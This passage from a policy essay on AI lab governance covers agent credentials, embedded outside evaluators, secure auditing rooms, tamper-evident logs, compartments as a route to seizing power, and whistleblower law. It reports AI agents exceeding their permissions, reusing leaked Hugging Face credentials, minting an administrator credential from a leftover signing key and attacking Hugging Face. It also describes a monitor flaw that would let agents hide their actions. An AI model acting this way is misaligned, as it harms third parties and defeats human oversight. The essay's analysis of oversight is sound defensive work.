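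There is also fairly good evidence for giving each agent its own identity. The shared credential had let agents build their first message board without exploiting any flaw, and METR had to search the transcripts to find out which agent wrote a message. But a lab has to make its services require an identity as well. OpenAI removed the shared credential in early July, and within days agents had built a new board using requests that needed no login.

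Short-lived permissions would probably have made some stolen credentials useless. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. If they had lasted only an hour, they might have expired before the agent found them. But expiry doesn't help if an agent can issue itself new permissions. On 19 July agents running a different OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used it to create a new administrator credential. A lab therefore also has to guard the keys that issue permissions and replace them after a breach.

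The evidence for naming a person responsible for each run is only circumstantial. OpenAI plans clearer rules on which teams must respond to an incident and who can stop a run. One set of tests involved tens of thousands of agents, so a person could realistically be responsible for a run but could not watch every agent in it. Someone responsible for the June test who knew what the team had seen in May might have stopped the test, or might have accepted the same explanation that the on-call staff did.

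More cases would help settle this. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically and investigate the most serious ones. If those logs recorded who was responsible for each run and when that person learned of the problem, researchers could check whether runs with a named owner stop sooner.

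## Outside evaluators, safety staff and whistleblowers

METR could study the July attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI let its team into the building, for a total of six days according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outsiders much more access to Anthropic through "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the promised access as employee-like, covering training, evaluation and deployment.

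Apollo tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its essay *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during development. Many risks also depend on the lab's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

### What the labs have granted since September

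Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company with which it already ran a joint business group. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. If a compartment's owner excludes those teams, METR is probably excluded too.

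OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One assessor, Goodfire, studies the inside of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms of the other three differ considerably from METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it can use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, much as the risk assessment teams do | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
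| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Apollo at OpenAI, six people for four months | Relevant code and data, training results, intermediate versions of models | Agreed claims, models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts | No published results on unreleased models |

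OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

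Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge, and on the published terms he is right. OpenAI presents the pilots as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which asked for less than Altman pledged.

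### Government testers and classified knowledge

Government institutes had access to the labs' models well before the embedded evaluators did. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an update on the company's work with CAISI and its British counterpart.

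A summary of that update, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), reports that CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attack built on them worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse every week, with tools the public doesn't have. This testing of products and safeguards was close and repeated, but narrower than examining how a lab trains and uses its models internally.

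Some government testers know secrets that the lab doesn't. From 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, tested Claude in a classified setting for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Its experts couldn't share their classified knowledge with Anthropic, so they wrote an unclassified list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to build a classifier. Anthropic reported that in preliminary tests the classifier caught about 95% of the harmful questions and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic could use the list without entering the government's compartment, but it had to trust the experts' choice of what to include.

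### What an extra reader adds and what a missing one costs

AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. By Nevo's arithmetic, if ten employees can read the weights and each has a 2% chance of leaking them, admitting six equally reliable evaluators raises the chance of a leak from 18% to 28%. With 50 employees, the same six evaluators raise it from 64% to 68%. A lab that already gives many employees access therefore has a weak case for excluding evaluators on security grounds.

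Keeping outside evaluators out is also risky, because they can find flaws in a lab's safeguards. According to the same newspaper report, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring system from the inside from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified this.

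Access also let METR question Anthropic's judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Someone who read only the public version of the risk report would have had much less evidence for that view.

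Readers still can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. That is a fair reason to protect algorithmic insights, but the public now has to trust METR on matters where it previously had to trust Anthropic.

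### Secure rooms for auditors

One way to ease the conflict is to let evaluators see more while making it harder for them to carry anything away. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose this in *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* (2024). A SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility, is the kind of room in which governments handle their most restricted intelligence. An auditor would use one as follows:

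1. She leaves her phone and other belongings at the door.
2. She works in a room shielded against sound and electromagnetic signals, which staff regularly search for hidden devices.
3. Inside, she has full access to the model, including its weights.
4. She leaves without papers or drives.

In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral leaked. Mistral had shared it with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them reportedly leaked it. These companies were business partners, not auditors, but the risk is similar whenever an outsider holds a copy.

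Volkov and colleagues also suggest a cheaper version, a laptop with no USB port or printer that connects only to the lab's research system. The METR and Redwood researchers worked in roughly this way, accompanied by staff and using OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises.

Such a laptop protects weights well. If a screen shows 2,500 bytes, someone who photographed one screen per second would need about 25 years to copy a two-terabyte file. But the 50-kilobyte training recipe fits on 10 to 20 screens, and an auditor can remember a one-line equation. This may explain why Anthropic kept model architecture from METR, and why OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Volkov and colleagues leave open how much a secure room would slow auditors down.

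### Tests that run where the weights are

Evaluators can also test a model without holding its weights. The evaluator writes a test, and the lab's system runs it on the model and returns only the results. Apollo can query intermediate versions of OpenAI's models this way, and Transluce can use some of its own tools.

According to Volkov and colleagues, asking a model questions and reading its answers isn't enough for a good audit, because many methods need to measure what happens inside the model. A lab could let the evaluator submit code that takes these measurements where the weights are stored and returns a short report. Someone must check that the code doesn't copy weights into the report, and an egress limit restricts how much could leak if that check fails.

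The evaluator also needs to know which model produced the answers. A lab that wanted a good result could connect her to a safer version than the one its researchers use. Anthropic's prototype for checking that an answer came from a particular set of weights could help, if someone other than Anthropic runs the check.

### A log that the lab can't rewrite alone

An outside party can help guard a log against tampering without reading it. The lab can send the log's latest hash to an evaluator every day, and she learns nothing about the compartments from it. If she later asks about an event, the lab shows her the entry, and she checks it against the hash she already has.

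With the simple hash chain described earlier, she would also need every later entry from that day. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then repeating the process with the results until one value remains. The lab can then prove that one entry in a day's log of 600,000 is genuine by showing that entry and 20 hashes. Web browsers use the same method to check public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

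The 2026 agreements let evaluators read selected records, but access alone doesn't give them anything to check those records against. Transluce will work on OpenAI's devices, and its published terms don't mention keeping a copy or a hash of any log.

### Could a compartment hide a seizure of power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) focuses on the risk from people inside the narrowest compartment. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who could stop the attempt if enough of them refused to help. AI systems that do those people's work could remove the need for their cooperation. A few leaders of a lab or a government might have a much stronger model than anyone else, or might secretly train models to be loyal to them.

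Compartments make this easier. Suppose the invented lab's chief executive and four engineers form a compartment called JUNIPER around an unreleased model. Need-to-know rules would keep out spies, but also the safety staff, the board and everyone else who might object. General Groves's compartments similarly left Vice-President Harry Truman uninformed about the Manhattan Project, though the President had approved it.

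Nobody has documented such a plot at an AI lab, and the argument depends on models that can replace large numbers of skilled people. But a lab has to design its compartments before it has such models, so the lack of a documented case is not very reassuring.

A log held only by the lab can't be relied on to expose misuse, because the chief executive can order an administrator to delete records or switch off logging for JUNIPER. The usual proposal is for several parties to hold the logs. A daily hash held by METR would reveal a deletion, but not a run that the system never logged.

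An outsider needs a source besides the lab's own log to find unlogged runs. If a cloud company rents 10,000 chips to the lab, the company can count 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the lab's log accounts for only 192,000, then 2,000 chips are either idle or being used without a record, and the outsider can ask which. This check works less well for a lab that owns its data centres.

Whoever holds the evidence must also be free to disclose it. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which helps if the committee is independent of the people under suspicion. Anthropic can't see the logs for Claude Gov, so if the agency's leaders misused the model, they would hold the evidence, and an inspector general or Congress would have to demand it.

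Shared logs are therefore a good answer to the argument only if people outside the small group hold them, can compare them with independent records and are allowed to report what they find. Until labs arrange this, it would be safer to tell the board and some safety staff what every compartment is for, even if they never see its methods.

### What California's SB 53 protects

Employees can reveal things that logs don't capture, such as an order to skip a test. California's SB 53 prohibits developers of frontier models from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a problem to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

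SB 53 protects safety staff who report concerns if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model will be involved in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it.

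These rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ALPINE engineer who noticed something dangerous might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 doesn't seem to protect embedded evaluators either, because they work for other organizations.

SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside researchers. Leopold Aschenbrenner said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was that he had shared a document on safety planning with three outside researchers for comment.

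Embedded evaluators are a poor channel for anonymous tips, at least at OpenAI. NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it. METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, which would make it easier for staff to speak openly.

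### Reports about classified work

An engineer who sees misuse on a classified network can't simply take the evidence to California's attorney general, because disclosing classified information to someone who isn't authorized to receive it can be a federal crime. SB 53 doesn't change that, and its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

The lawful channels for whistleblowers are inspectors general and Congress. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, an employee of an intelligence agency or its contractor can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the agency's head has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. Employees of defence contractors can complain to the Department of Defense's inspector general.

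These officials can read the evidence, but the employee usually can't tell the public, or even lab colleagues who lack clearance, what happened next. Protection for contractors has also been patchy. Congress gave intelligence contractors' employees statutory protection against reprisals only in 2018, nearly five years after Snowden, a contractor, left for Hong Kong.

### When monitoring catches the person who reports

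Insider-threat monitoring is designed to detect people who open files outside their usual work and copy them. A safety researcher collecting evidence for a complaint may do the same. In the earlier example, an engineer who normally saved ten confidential files a day set off the alarm by saving 26. Someone who gathered 30 documents for the attorney general would set it off too.

*The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the US Food and Drug Administration, while investigating a suspected leak, had secretly monitored scientists who had complained about its reviews of medical devices. The agency collected more than 80,000 pages, including messages to members of Congress and to lawyers. By then, Executive Order 13587 had barred insider-threat programmes from seeking to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing, but software that counts copied files can't distinguish copying for a lawful report from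 theft.

RAND lists whistleblower protection among its measures for AI labs. Such protection can improve security because staff who trust the official channel have less reason to take documents to a newspaper. They may also report a suspicious colleague sooner, which several people in Teixeira's unit failed to do.

A lab can reduce the conflict without switching off its monitoring. It can let staff file reports from their own devices through a channel run by an outside firm, since a report from a work laptop would put the reporter's name in the log. It can also require two people, one of them outside the reporter's chain of command, to approve any search of a named employee's history. The system should log those searches too, because if a manager looks up a researcher's activity the day after she complains, that entry is evidence for her in a retaliation case.
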